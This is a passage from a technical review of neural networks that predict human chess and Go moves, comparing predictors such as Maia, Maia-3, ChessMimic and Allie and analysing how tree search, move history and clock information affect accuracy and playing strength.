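Good accuracy does not require a single network for all ratings. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) returned to separate networks, with one 9-million-parameter network for each of 14 rating bands. Johnson trained one from scratch on games by players rated 1800 to 1900, then adapted it to each of the other bands with only one or two passes through that band's games. The networks receive the last 12 half-moves and the time left on the player's clock, and they don't use Geometric Attention Bias.

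ChessMimic predicted moves better than Maia-2 in every band on 4,775,033 blitz positions from April 2026. Its accuracy falls between those of the 5-million and 23-million-parameter versions of Maia-3. The clock input makes it hard to tell how much of this performance comes from the design.

Johnson also changed ChessMimic's training penalty from cross-entropy to the Brier loss, which is the sum over all legal moves of (p − y)², where p is the move's predicted probability and y is 1 for the move played and 0 for the others. Like cross-entropy, the Brier loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match how often players choose each move. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the average loss is 0.54 for the well-matched predictor and 0.78 for the overconfident one, which puts 0.98 on A.

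ChessMimic looks up memorized human moves in very common situations, mainly in the opening, and uses its network for everything else. Johnson removed from training any position that had occurred more than 1,000 times with the same 12 preceding half-moves, and stored the moves people had played there in a database. When the program plays, it checks this database first.

*UniMaia* starts from a strong Leela network that was trained to win. It freezes the network's parameters and adds a second branch that reads a text description of the game, with details such as the players' ratings, the time control and the opening. At first the branch has no effect, so the program chooses the same moves as Leela. Training on human games then adjusts only the branch and the text encoder. *UniMaia* describes the resulting human-move accuracy as competitive with that of dedicated predictors.

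Much of what Leela's network learned in order to win thus also helps predict the moves of people who often fail to win. UniMaia shows that a model can predict human moves without searching when it makes each prediction. But it still draws on a great deal of search done before its own training began, because Leela learned from the results of tree search.

### What earlier moves and the clock add

Under the rules of chess, most of a game's history doesn't affect which move is best. A few details matter, such as whether a king has already moved, but programs can record these separately. Tang and colleagues judged that history had only a small effect on human choices and left it out of Maia-2 to speed up training. Several measurements suggest that history affects human choices more than they thought.

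McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves raised its accuracy by about 3 points. *Chessformer* lists the original Maia as using no history, but the 2020 paper says it did. If Maia was run without history on the Allie test set, its 51.6% result there understates its accuracy. Giving a small Maia-3 model seven earlier positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and giving it 31 brought no further gain. *Otter* (2026) reports that a predictor given the last 20 moves gained 5.24 points over a version given only the current position. Otter combines the history with rating and time information, so its gain may not come from history alone.

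In Maia-3, the gain from seeing earlier moves was largest for weak players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. If earlier moves helped mainly by revealing players' plans, we would expect the gain to be at least as large for strong players, who presumably plan more. *Chessformer* suggests instead that earlier moves give the network information about the player, which helps most where people of the same rating differ most. Earlier moves may also show what has caught the player's attention, such as a piece the opponent just moved.

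Clock data can also improve move prediction slightly. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two networks of about 23 million parameters based on Maia-3's design. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on recent moves, while the other received zeros instead. On nearly 1.5 million positions from May 2026, the clock data raised accuracy from 55.46% to 56.19%. The gain was 0.58 points when players had more than half their time left and 2.45 points when they had less than 5% left.

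Both networks predicted moves more accurately when players were in severe time trouble than when they had plenty of time (56.6% versus 54.2% for the network without clock information). This is surprising because researchers usually discard moves made in time trouble as erratic. The likely explanation is that players run short of time late in the game, when there are fewer pieces and often fewer sensible moves. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how time pressure affects a player's choice in a given position.

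To isolate the effect of the clock, Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions fixed and changed only the time information. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. Blunders made up 11.4% of the moves sampled from the network with clock information, compared with 9.5% for the network without it. When the researchers gave the network with clock information false readings showing plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%.

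The network carries out the same computation whatever clock reading it receives. It can imitate a player who has no time to calculate without calculating less itself, because it has learned how players' errors vary with the time left. This test doesn't settle whether the network could do as well at imitating someone who has thought for ten minutes, because nearly all the games were bullet or blitz.

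### Comparing accuracies from different tests

An accuracy of 56% on one test set may be a better result than 57% on another, because accuracy depends partly on the mix of players in the set. Suppose a predictor matches 50% of weak players' moves and 60% of strong players' moves. It scores 52% on a set with four weak players for every strong one, and 58% if the proportions are reversed. That six-point difference is larger than the gap between the original Maia and Maia-3 on the Allie set.

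Maia-2 scored 53.25% on the rapid games in its own paper and 52.0% on the blitz games in the Allie set. The 53.25% is an average that weights three rating groups equally, although the strongest group supplied only 8% of the positions. Weighting every position equally gives 52.8%.

The time control and the mix of ratings affect a score, and so do other choices on which researchers differ, such as how many opening moves to remove and whether to keep moves made in time trouble. One predictor may also receive the clock time or the previous moves as input while another does not. For this reason, *UniMaia* separates its tests with text prompts from those with fixed information about the game.

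Small differences can be due to chance even on a shared test set. The margin of ±0.1 points reported for the Allie set is about what 884,049 independent positions would give. But positions from the same game are not independent, because they share players and often plans, so the true margin is probably wider. Johnson avoided most of this problem by using only one position from each game. The 5-point gap between Maia-2 and Maia-3 is far too large to be sampling error. Dziwniel and Lu also obtained the same 57.1% when they ran the published Maia-3 model on its own test data.

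### How close the predictors are to the limit

Maia-3's accuracy rose by 1.2 points as it grew from 5 million to 23 million parameters, and by another 0.5 points from 23 million to 79 million. The gain per doubling fell from about 0.55 points to 0.28. *Chessformer* suggests that the slowdown means the predictors are nearing the noise limit for weak and intermediate players, where accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. In its explanation, these players' moves are simple enough to model, but their inconsistency limits how accurately they can be predicted. Strong players are more consistent and harder to model, so there is more room for improvement.

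This is plausible, but a slowdown in one family of models is indirect evidence. The models have the same number of layers, the same inputs and the same number of training steps, and any of these could limit their accuracy. The limit of about 50% also applies only to predictions made from the information Maia-3 receives about a game, and the clock results suggest that a predictor with more information could exceed it.

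The limit is far below 100% in any case, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticises move-matching accuracy for penalising this variation. In the example with moves A, B and C, a perfect imitation of these players would choose moves at random in the right proportions and match a player's move only 46% of the time, compared with 60% for a predictor that always names A. At 57%, Maia-3 may already match a player's moves more often than another person of the same rating would.

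## The same predictor with and without tree search

Comparing two different predictors, such as Maia-3 and Allie, reveals little about the effect of search, because their networks, training games and inputs differ as well. Two research groups avoided this problem by running the original Maia networks both with and without a tree search. Search made the predictions much worse in one group's tests and slightly better in the other's.

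### Ten rollouts

While designing Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the networks alone with versions that ran 10 rollouts of MCTS before each prediction. Search lowered move-matching accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and running more rollouts made no difference. A loss of that size would take the 1900 network from about 53% to between 43% and 48%, roughly level with the best engine in the study, which reached 46%. They therefore left search out of Maia.

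Tree search looks for good moves, which people often miss, so it is not surprising if adding it lowers accuracy at predicting human moves. But how far the moves it picks differ from the predicted human moves depends on the search settings, especially one of them.

### How the search picks a move to explore

In each rollout, the program works down the tree by choosing, at every position, the move a with the highest score

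Q(a) + c_puct · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, p(a) is the probability the policy gives a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total for all moves from the same position. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. The constant c_puct sets the size of the bonus relative to the value.

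In the rollout example from the beginning, the policy gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search had tried A twice, with an average value of −0.2, and B once, with a value of +0.1. With c_puct at 1, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × 1.73 / 3, or about 0.15, and B scores 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.73 / 2, or about 0.36, so the program explores B. With c_puct at 5, the bonuses are five times as large, so A scores 1.53 and B scores 1.40, and the program goes back to A despite its poor results.

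Move C has no average value yet because the search has never tried it, so the programmer has to supply one. Jacob and colleagues note that programs do this differently and that their designers often don't document the choice. Some programs treat an untried move as a loss, and others use the position's running average, sometimes with a deduction. Jacob and colleagues used the plain average over the moves already tried, which is −0.05 here. C then scores about 0.12 with c_puct at 1 and 0.82 with c_puct at 5, and comes last in both cases.

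### Fifty rollouts

Jacob and colleagues ran tree search on three of the published Maia networks, using 50 rollouts per move and testing five values of c_puct. The policy and the value estimate both came from human games, so the search concentrated on replies that people would be likely to play and judged the resulting positions by how games between people of that level tend to end. Jacob and colleagues excluded the same kinds of moves that were excluded from the Maia tests. Each chess network in the table predicts players from the rating band it was trained on.

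| Network | No search | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | **51.3%** | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | **52.9%** | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | **54.3%** | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | **58.5%** | 58.1% | 57.1% |

With a suitable setting, search improved all four networks. The gains in chess were 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500, and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The standard errors are about 0.1 points or less, so the gain at 1900 is clear, but the gain at 1100 is barely distinguishable from zero. Low values of c_puct made every network worse. Maia1100 lost the most, dropping 3.7 points at a c_puct of 0.5.

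These are net figures, so the gain can be very small even when search changes many predictions. Search sometimes replaces a wrong prediction of the human move with the right one, and sometimes does the reverse. A net gain of 1.1 points could come from search correcting 3% of the predictions and spoiling 1.9%.

Jacob and colleagues trained the Go network to predict professionals' moves on about 73,000 games played up to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 from the next two years. Without search, it predicted 57.8% of moves correctly, which matched or slightly exceeded the best earlier result on that collection of games. The open-source program KataGo, which learned through self-play, matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves, depending on the size of its network.

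### Search as a compromise between value and human play

The role of c_puct becomes clearer in an analysis by Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They showed that the share of visits each move receives in this kind of search approximates the solution of a simple optimization problem. Out of all possible policies y, the search approximately finds the one that maximizes

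Σ_a Q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(p‖y).

The sum is the average value of the moves that y would play. KL(p‖y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far y departs from the original policy p:

KL(p‖y) = Σ_a p(a)·log(p(a)/y(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows without limit as y neglects moves that p considers likely. The minus sign makes it a penalty, and the weight of the penalty is

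λ = c_puct·√N / (|A| + N),

where |A| is the number of legal moves. A higher c_puct keeps the search closer to the original policy. More rollouts loosen the tie, since for large N the weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In an engine built to win, the policy is a starting guess that a long search should be free to override. In a human-move predictor, closeness to the policy is desirable in itself, so Jacob and colleagues call the human policy an anchor. The general method is known as KL-regularized search.

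For fixed values, the best policy is

y(a) = λ·p(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the human policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the search values them at 0.5 and 0.6. On the scale from −1 to +1, the less popular move is better by 0.1, which is worth 5 percentage points of expected score.

If λ is 1, α is about 1.532. The first move gets 0.7 / 1.032 ≈ 0.68 and the second gets 0.3 / 0.932 ≈ 0.32, so the prediction barely changes. If λ is 0.1, α is about 0.6548, and the probabilities are 0.07 / 0.1548 ≈ 0.45 and 0.03 / 0.0548 ≈ 0.55, so the second move becomes the predicted one. With no penalty, the second move would get all the probability, however small its advantage.

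In each of the experiment's five settings, one of the 50 visits goes to the starting position itself, which leaves 49 for the moves. Jacob and colleagues dropped the |A| term from the weight because it would distort the result with so few visits. Without that term, λ is c_puct·√49/49, or c_puct/7. The last column gives the advantage in expected score that the less popular move would need to become the first choice.

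| c_puct | λ | Policy after search | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.68 / 0.32 | 57 points |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 29 points |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 11 points |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 3 points |

Maia1100 did best with c_puct at 5. At that setting, search overrules a 70–30 preference only when the less likely move is drastically better, such as one that saves a piece. Maia1900 did best at 2, where an advantage of about 11 points is enough, close to the 10-point loss of winning chances that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count as a blunder. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the best setting falls as rating rises because stronger players respond to smaller differences in value. When the policy gives two moves nearly equal probability, a much smaller advantage is enough. With probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 and c_puct at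 5, an advantage of 3 points would change the first choice.

These thresholds are only a rough guide to a real search of 50 rollouts. Grill and colleagues give a bound of (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) on how far the visit shares can be from the ideal policy when that policy stays fixed. For 30 legal moves, the bound is 0.36 after 50 rollouts and 0.73 after 10. This is the worst case, but it means that very short searches can behave quite differently from the formula.

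### Why the two experiments disagreed

Both groups searched with Maia networks, and both report results for the 1100 and 1900 versions. A difference in network quality therefore cannot explain why one search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and the other raised it by up to 1.1.

The search settings are the most obvious possible explanation for the conflicting results. Jacob and colleagues say that a later 2020 report from the Maia group, on modelling individual players, also found that search reduced accuracy, and that it used "the parameters of a standard engine". They attribute their own opposite result to a different range of parameters. However, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's original paper gives neither c_puct nor any other search setting for its 10-rollout test. They may have used an engine's usual settings there too, since they built Maia from Leela's design, but this is conjecture.

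A low c_puct could explain why search reduced accuracy in the earlier test, but it less easily explains why the drop was as large as 5 to 10 points. Even at 0.5, the lowest value Jacob and colleagues tried, Maia1100 lost only 3.7 points and Maia1900 only 0.8. A search of 10 rollouts should also stay closer to the human policy than a search of 50 with the same c_puct, because λ is more than twice as large. So if c_puct alone was responsible, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg must have used a very low value.

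Another possible explanation is the default value given to untried moves. With 10 rollouts and 30 legal moves, the search leaves at least 20 moves untried. If the default value is high, the search tends to spread its visits over many moves, and then one or two visits can decide the prediction. Grill and colleagues also point out that a search with few rollouts may discover a good move too late for the visit counts to reflect it. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that more rollouts didn't help, which suggests that having too few was not the only problem. Their finding fits better with a search in which the human policy had already lost most of its influence. Repeating the full range of c_puct values with 10 rollouts, and reporting every setting, would probably settle the matter.

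The earlier result still holds for the one search it tested, but it doesn't show that tree search in general makes human moves harder to predict.

### A large gain in strength

Search changed the networks' playing strength far more than their accuracy. For each setting, Jacob and colleagues had Maia1900 with search play 1,000 games against the same network without it. Both sides sampled their moves from their policies at temperature 1, and draws counted as half a win. The rating gaps in the table come from applying the Elo formula to these scores.

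| c_puct | Change in accuracy | Score against the network alone | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 points | 72.2% | 166 |
| 5 | +0.8 points | 79.5% | 235 |
| 2 | +1.1 points | 88.0% | 346 |
| 1 | +0.6 points | 92.2% | 429 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 points | 94.4% | 491 |

The program kept getting stronger as c_puct fell, while its accuracy at predicting human moves rose and then dropped. With c_puct at 1, it scored over 90% against the network without search and still predicted human moves better than that network did. At 0.5, it was even stronger but predicted human moves less accurately than the network alone.

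Random draws at temperature 1 sometimes produce moves to which the network gives a low probability, and the program with search might have won mainly by avoiding them. Jacob and colleagues therefore repeated the matches at a temperature of 0.3, which makes such moves much rarer. The score of the program with search fell at high values of c_puct, from 72.2% to 62.4% at 10, but hardly changed at low values and was still 86.1% at 2. The Go network gained about as much from search, scoring 87.6% with c_puct at 2 and temperature 1.

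The extra strength matters for imitation because the network without search is too weak. Jacob and colleagues concluded from the ratings of the Maia accounts on Lichess that the 1900 network plays clearly worse than the people it learned from, even at low temperature, except in bullet, where those people have almost no time to think. They estimated the shortfall at hundreds of rating points and argued that a well-tuned search could remove it while also predicting individual moves better. However, they did not test this against human opponents, and a gap measured between two versions of one network may not carry over to games against people.

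A network can evidently predict 53.2% of human moves and still be several hundred rating points weaker than the players it imitates. A game lasts dozens of moves, and one bad blunder can lose it. If the network hangs a piece once every two games and those players would do so once every five, the difference hardly lowers its accuracy but does hurt its results. A search of 50 rollouts is well suited to catching such blunders.

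### The whole distribution of moves

Search might improve the predictor's first choice while making its other probabilities worse, so Jacob and colleagues also measured cross-entropy. They could not take the probabilities from visit counts, because a search of 50 rollouts leaves many legal moves unvisited, and cross-entropy is infinite if the human played a move with zero probability. They ran the search as usual, then computed the smooth policy from the formula above using the values it found.

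Tree search lowered the cross-entropy of Maia1900 from 1.440 to 1.418 (c_puct = 2), that of Maia1500 from 1.476 to 1.465 (c_puct = 5), and that of the Go network from 1.388 to 1.359 (c_puct = 5). These differences are several times the largest standard error, 0.0033, but small in practical terms. For Maia1900, the typical probability assigned to the human's move rose from 23.7% to 24.2%.

With c_puct at 1, Maia1900's accuracy was 0.6 points better than without search, but its cross-entropy was slightly higher than the 1.443 it had without search. A search that relies this heavily on its own values can pick the most popular move more often while giving too little probability to the alternatives that many people choose. A program meant to play like a varied group of people therefore needs to stay closer to the human policy than one meant only to make the best single guess.

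### Longer games

If search helps because people calculate, it should help more when they have time to calculate. Jacob and colleagues split the test positions by time control and used the best c_puct for each network. The table lists the games from shortest to longest by Lichess's estimate of their length.

| Time control | Estimated length | Gain for Maia1500 | Gain for Maia1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
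| 3+0 | 180 s | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 3+2 | 260 s | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 5+0 | 300 s | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 5+3 | 420 s | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 10+0 | 600 s | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 15+15 | 1500 s | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |

The trend is clear for Maia1900 but weaker for Maia1500, where it levels off after the shortest games. Some rows are based on few games, and the accuracies for the 15+15 games have standard errors of about 0.4 points for Maia1500 and 0.6 for Maia1900. The estimated gains should be more precise than that, because both versions are compared on the same positions.

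Without search, accuracy did not fall at longer time controls. Maia1900 matched 53.0% of moves in 3+0 games and 53.7% in 15+15 games. This counts against the idea that moves people had time to calculate are harder for a single pass to predict. The longer games seem to contain more regularities that search captures but the network alone does not. However, Lichess rates formats separately, so a 1900 player in a 15+15 game may not be as strong as a 1900 player in a 3+0 game. The time control also doesn't show how long a player spent on each move, since a player in a slow game can still recapture instantly.

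### What search adds to the prediction

Jacob and colleagues attribute the larger gains for stronger players and longer games to deeper planning, but the gains could also arise because search makes a network's moves better. Strong players make better moves than weak ones, and people make better moves when they have more time, so a stronger predictor will match their moves more often, even if its search looks nothing like their thinking. The results for players rated above each network's training band favour this explanation, because search improved predictions for them even more than for players within the band. Adding search to Maia1100 makes it play more like a somewhat better player, which helps it predict such players.

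Whether a predictor needs search depends on which explanation is right. If search helps by finding good moves that the networks miss, a larger or better-trained network might find those moves in a single pass. *Chessformer* takes a similar view, describing earlier work on strong play as "relying on search to shore up weak human-aligned models". Maia was small, with six blocks of layers and 64 channels. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried a version with 24 blocks and 320 channels, which they say gave a small improvement but took much more computation.

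The Go result weakly supports the same view. Search improved prediction of professional players' moves by 0.7 points, less than for 1900-rated chess players, even though we might expect it to help most with professionals, who plan deeply. The Go network had 20 blocks and may already have captured more of what search would add. Go and chess differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

Jacob and colleagues also tested Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Ordinary tree search does not work in such games, so they developed another search algorithm that penalizes departures from the human policy. With a moderate penalty, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the network alone and scored about 1.4 times as many points. Search did not clearly improve prediction, perhaps because it looked only one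 turn ahead or because the value of a move in Diplomacy depends so much on what the six other players do.

### Adding search to Maia-3

Maia-3 is a harder test because its network already predicts much of what earlier predictors missed. *Chessformer* evaluates it as a human-move predictor without search, and nobody appears to have repeated the 50-rollout experiment on it. The closest is the program in *Matilda*, which combines a frozen Maia-3 with Stockfish.

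Instead of using the search formula above, this program has Maia-3 assign probabilities to the legal moves and Stockfish search the position and evaluate candidate moves. A small additional network, trained on human games, then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities using Stockfish's results, the time control and a learned description of the individual player's style. This network replaces c_puct. It can learn from examples how much a given evaluation should count, whereas Jacob and colleagues applied one fixed weight to every position.

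Tree search raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on later Lichess blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, and cut cross-entropy by 18.5%. The description of the player's style contributed a further 0.2 points. Jacob and colleagues found a gain of 1.1 points for 1900-rated players over all time controls, and 2.2 points in the slowest games they tested. The network that gained 6 points was also much better than theirs before search was added. *Matilda* also reports a similar result in Go.

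This is the best evidence so far that search can supply something a strong single-pass predictor lacks. It isolates the effect of search less well than the experiments on the original Maia, because the complete program adds a newly trained network as well as a search. *Matilda* addresses this with pairs of training runs that start from the same random seed, and attributes the gain to search rather than to the additional training data. Stockfish also adds its own evaluation of positions, which is far more accurate than anything Maia-3 learned from human results, so some of the benefit may come from that evaluation rather than from looking ahead.

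Maia-3 is also likely to be weakest for players rated 3000, because its designers balanced the training games across 100-point rating bands but put all games above 2600 into a single band. A network trained on more elite games, or trained to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations, might close part of the gap without searching.

For players rated below 2500, who include nearly everyone on Lichess, *Matilda* had no search results to use, and its program preserves Maia-3's performance. Search improved the original Maia networks by between 0.2 and 1.1 points in that range. Maia-3 may have less to gain, but only a direct test would show whether search still helps.

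## Allie: search time set by predicted human thinking time

Jacob and colleagues ran 50 rollouts for every move, but people think longer about some moves than others. A player may take back a piece in half a second and then spend fifteen seconds deciding whether to attack. Zhang and colleagues built Allie, which predicts both a person's move and how long they would think about it, and made the length of its tree search depend on the predicted time. They then had Allie play thousands of games against people, so they could measure its strength as well as its accuracy.

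### One network with three outputs

Allie is a 355-million-parameter transformer that treats a chess game much as a language model treats text. Its vocabulary consists mainly of 1,968 moves, each written as a starting square and a destination square, and its input is the list of moves played so far. It never receives the board, so it has to infer where the pieces are. It does this reliably. Its most probable move was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves. The lowest rate was 96.6%, in random-game positions where the king was in check.

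Zhang and colleagues started from the parameters of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had trained on ordinary text, and replaced only the part that represents individual words. They then trained the network for about 40 passes over 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band.

The time control and both players' ratings come before the first move in Allie's input. Each rating is a mix of two learned tokens, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, so a player rated 1500 gets 60% of the weak token and 40% of the strong one. A separate token for every rating would have left most tokens with few games to learn from, and nothing to indicate that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same. Maia-3 later adopted the same method with a wider range.

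The network's last layer feeds three outputs. One gives each move a probability, with resigning treated as one more move. Another predicts how many seconds a person would take, and the third predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 to +1. The training loss for each move is

−log p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²,

where t̂ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v̂ and v are the predicted and actual results.

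Allie learned its value estimate entirely from the results of human games, with no chess engine involved in training. The estimate still correlated with game results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations from million-position searches, and slightly better at some stages of the game. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Allie is given the players' ratings and Stockfish is not.

### Rollouts in proportion to thinking time

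Allie's adaptive search sets the number of rollouts for each move to

N = ⌊c · t̂⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The researchers chose the constant c so that the search averages 50 rollouts per move. If the average predicted thinking time were 4 seconds, for example, c would be 12.5. A recapture with a predicted time of 0.8 seconds would then get 10 rollouts, and a difficult decision with a predicted time of 12 seconds would get 150. A fixed search would give both moves 50.

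With a fixed c_puct, the longer searches would also depart further from the human policy, because the penalty weight λ would be only about a quarter as large with 150 rollouts as with 10. Zhang and colleagues keep λ constant by raising c_puct in proportion to √N, which makes c_puct 3.9 times as large in the longer search. An unpopular move therefore needs the same advantage to become Allie's first choice in either search, but the longer search estimates that advantage better because it examines more continuations.

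The researchers reasoned that people calculate more deeply in positions where they think longer, so a deeper search might model them better in those positions. But thinking time is only a rough sign of calculation, because a player may also hesitate between two equally good moves or look away from the screen.

### Predicted moves, times and resignations

Adaptive search raised Allie's move-matching accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%, which is about 1,800 more matched moves across the 884,049 test positions. Zhang and colleagues gained slightly more, 0.3 points, by roughly doubling the size of the network. The benefit of adaptive search appeared for players rated 2300 and above. If these players supplied a fifth of the test positions and accounted for the whole gain, accuracy on their moves would have risen by about 1 point, similar to the 1.1-point gain that Jacob and colleagues found for Maia1900.

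A fixed search of 50 rollouts reached the same 55.9%, and its accuracy was nearly identical across the rating range. This is disappointing for the idea behind adaptive search, because if people calculate most where they think longest, moving rollouts to those positions should have improved the predictions. It may have improved predictions for the slowest moves and made others slightly worse. Comparing accuracy by actual thinking time would show whether this happened.

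Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones, so they account for about half of the variance. They tend to be too short when people think for a long time, as we would expect from a network that minimises squared error. Suppose nine of ten players in similar positions move after 2 seconds and the tenth takes 22. The best single prediction is the average, 4 seconds, which is far too short for the tenth player. Allie's input also includes the time control but not the time left on the clock, which would obviously be useful.

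Allie resigns if it gives resigning a higher probability than any legal move and its value estimate is below −0.9, which means an expected score of less than 5%. Under this rule, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human player continued.

### Games against people

Zhang and colleagues put five systems on Lichess and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people over several weeks. Three versions of Allie were set to their opponent's rating. One sampled its moves from the network's policy at temperature 1, another added a fixed search of 50 rollouts, and the third used adaptive search. A fourth, "greedy" version was always set to a rating of 2500 and played the network's most probable move. The fifth system was the original Maia, using whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating.

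A well-calibrated sparring partner should score about 50% against opponents of any strength. To measure how far each system was from this, the researchers sorted the games into groups by the opponent's rating, with each group covering 200 points. For each group B, they calculated the skill calibration error

SCE(B) = |SystemElo(B) − HumanElo(B)|,

where HumanElo is the opponents' average rating and SystemElo is the rating implied by the system's score against them. If a system scores 75% against opponents who average 1500, for instance, its performance rating is 1693 and its error is 193.

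| System | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, policy alone | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, greedy at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |

Against players rated 2500, the policy alone performed at 2136, which corresponds to a score of about 11%. Fixed search raised the score to roughly 26%, and adaptive search raised it to slightly more than half. Against players rated 1100, the policy alone was the best calibrated of the five, playing 34 points too strong, compared with 96 for adaptive search.

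Adaptive search therefore added about 390 points against the strongest opponents and about 60 against the weakest. One likely reason is that when Allie imitates a player rated 1100, its policy and value estimate both reflect games between weak players, so the search assumes weak replies and gives sound and risky moves more similar scores. The settings for strong players give the search more accurate information.

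The most surprising result is that the two kinds of search were 210 points apart against 2500-rated players, even though they used the same average number of rollouts and predicted human moves equally well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that humanlike reasoning at critical positions helps a program reach expert strength. A simpler explanation is that a few positions decide a game and that searching longer in those helps, however the program finds them. Comparing Allie with a version that searched longest where its own policy was most uncertain would show whether human thinking times have any special value.

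### How much the live study can show

If the games were spread evenly, each system played about 190 games in each of eight rating groups. A score based on that many games has a standard error equivalent to about 25 rating points. Because calibration errors are measured as absolute values, even a perfectly calibrated system would show a mean error of about 20 points by chance. The 210-point gap between the two searches is much too large to be chance. Their 31-point difference in mean error is less certain, and about half of it comes from the strongest group of opponents.

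The players also knew they were facing a bot, so they may have taken more risks or played less seriously than usual. This knowledge also makes their answers to the survey after each game hard to interpret. In that survey, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. Some players complained that Allie took a long time over positions with only one sensible move. Zhang and colleagues suggest a Turing test in which players would not know whether their opponent was human.

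Maia was at a disadvantage against strong players, because the best of its nine networks had learned from players rated 1900 to 1999. The study doesn't show how a version trained on stronger players would have done. The current Maia can be set to any rating from 600 to 2600, according to the Maia Chess website.

Zhang and colleagues describe Allie's strength against 2500-rated opponents as that of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess. That is generous, because their ratings come from Lichess, while the usual grandmaster threshold of 2500 refers to FIDE ratings. Chessiverse, a site that offers chess bots, estimates that Lichess blitz ratings are roughly 200 to 400 points higher than FIDE ratings. By that estimate, Allie played like someone with a FIDE rating between 2100 and 2300. A Lichess rating of 2500 is still higher than that of 99.6% of the site's players.

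All the training and test games were blitz, so the results are weak evidence about slower play. Zhang and colleagues note that there are far fewer slow games online to train on.

### The Maia bots on Lichess

Three of the original Maia networks have played on Lichess since 2020, which gives a longer record of how well predictors play without search. The bot maia1 uses the network trained on players rated 1100 to 1199, and maia9 uses the one trained on players rated 1900 to 1999. The last column shows how far each rating was above or below the network's training range.

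| Bot | Format | Rating | Source | Distance from training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | Bullet | 1520 | Lichess, May 2024 | 321 above |
| maia1 | Blitz | 1459 | Lichess, June 2024 | 260 above |
| maia1 | Rapid | 1513 | Lichess, May 2024 | 314 above |
| maia1 | Classical | 1578 | Lichess, June 2024 | 379 above |
| maia9 | Blitz | 1644 | Lichess, June 2024 | 256 below |
| maia9 | Rapid | 1782 | Lichess, June 2024 | 118 below |
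| maia9 | Classical | 1728 | Lichess, a user's blog | 172 below |

The ratings drift over time, but not enough to change the pattern. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives maia1 a blitz rating of 1487, and Lichess showed maia9 at 1686 in April 2026. The table has no bullet rating for maia9, but Jacob and colleagues found that bullet was the only format in which the 1900 network matched the players whose games it was trained on.

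The Maia networks' training ranges are 800 points apart, but the bots' blitz ratings were only 185 points apart. A Lichess blogger writing about chess puzzles had found only small differences between the networks, and was surprised that the bots' ratings were also within 200 points of each other.

Maia's creators expected every version to play above its training range. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Maia Chess's instructions, which tell users to turn search off, give the same reason for describing the networks as stronger than their training ratings. The expectation fits maia1 but not maia9. Something must weaken maia9 by more than the committee effect strengthens it, and the obvious candidate is its lack of calculation. Players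 rated 1100 lose many games through mistakes that a committee would avoid, while players rated 1900 make fewer of these mistakes and more often win by seeing a few moves ahead.

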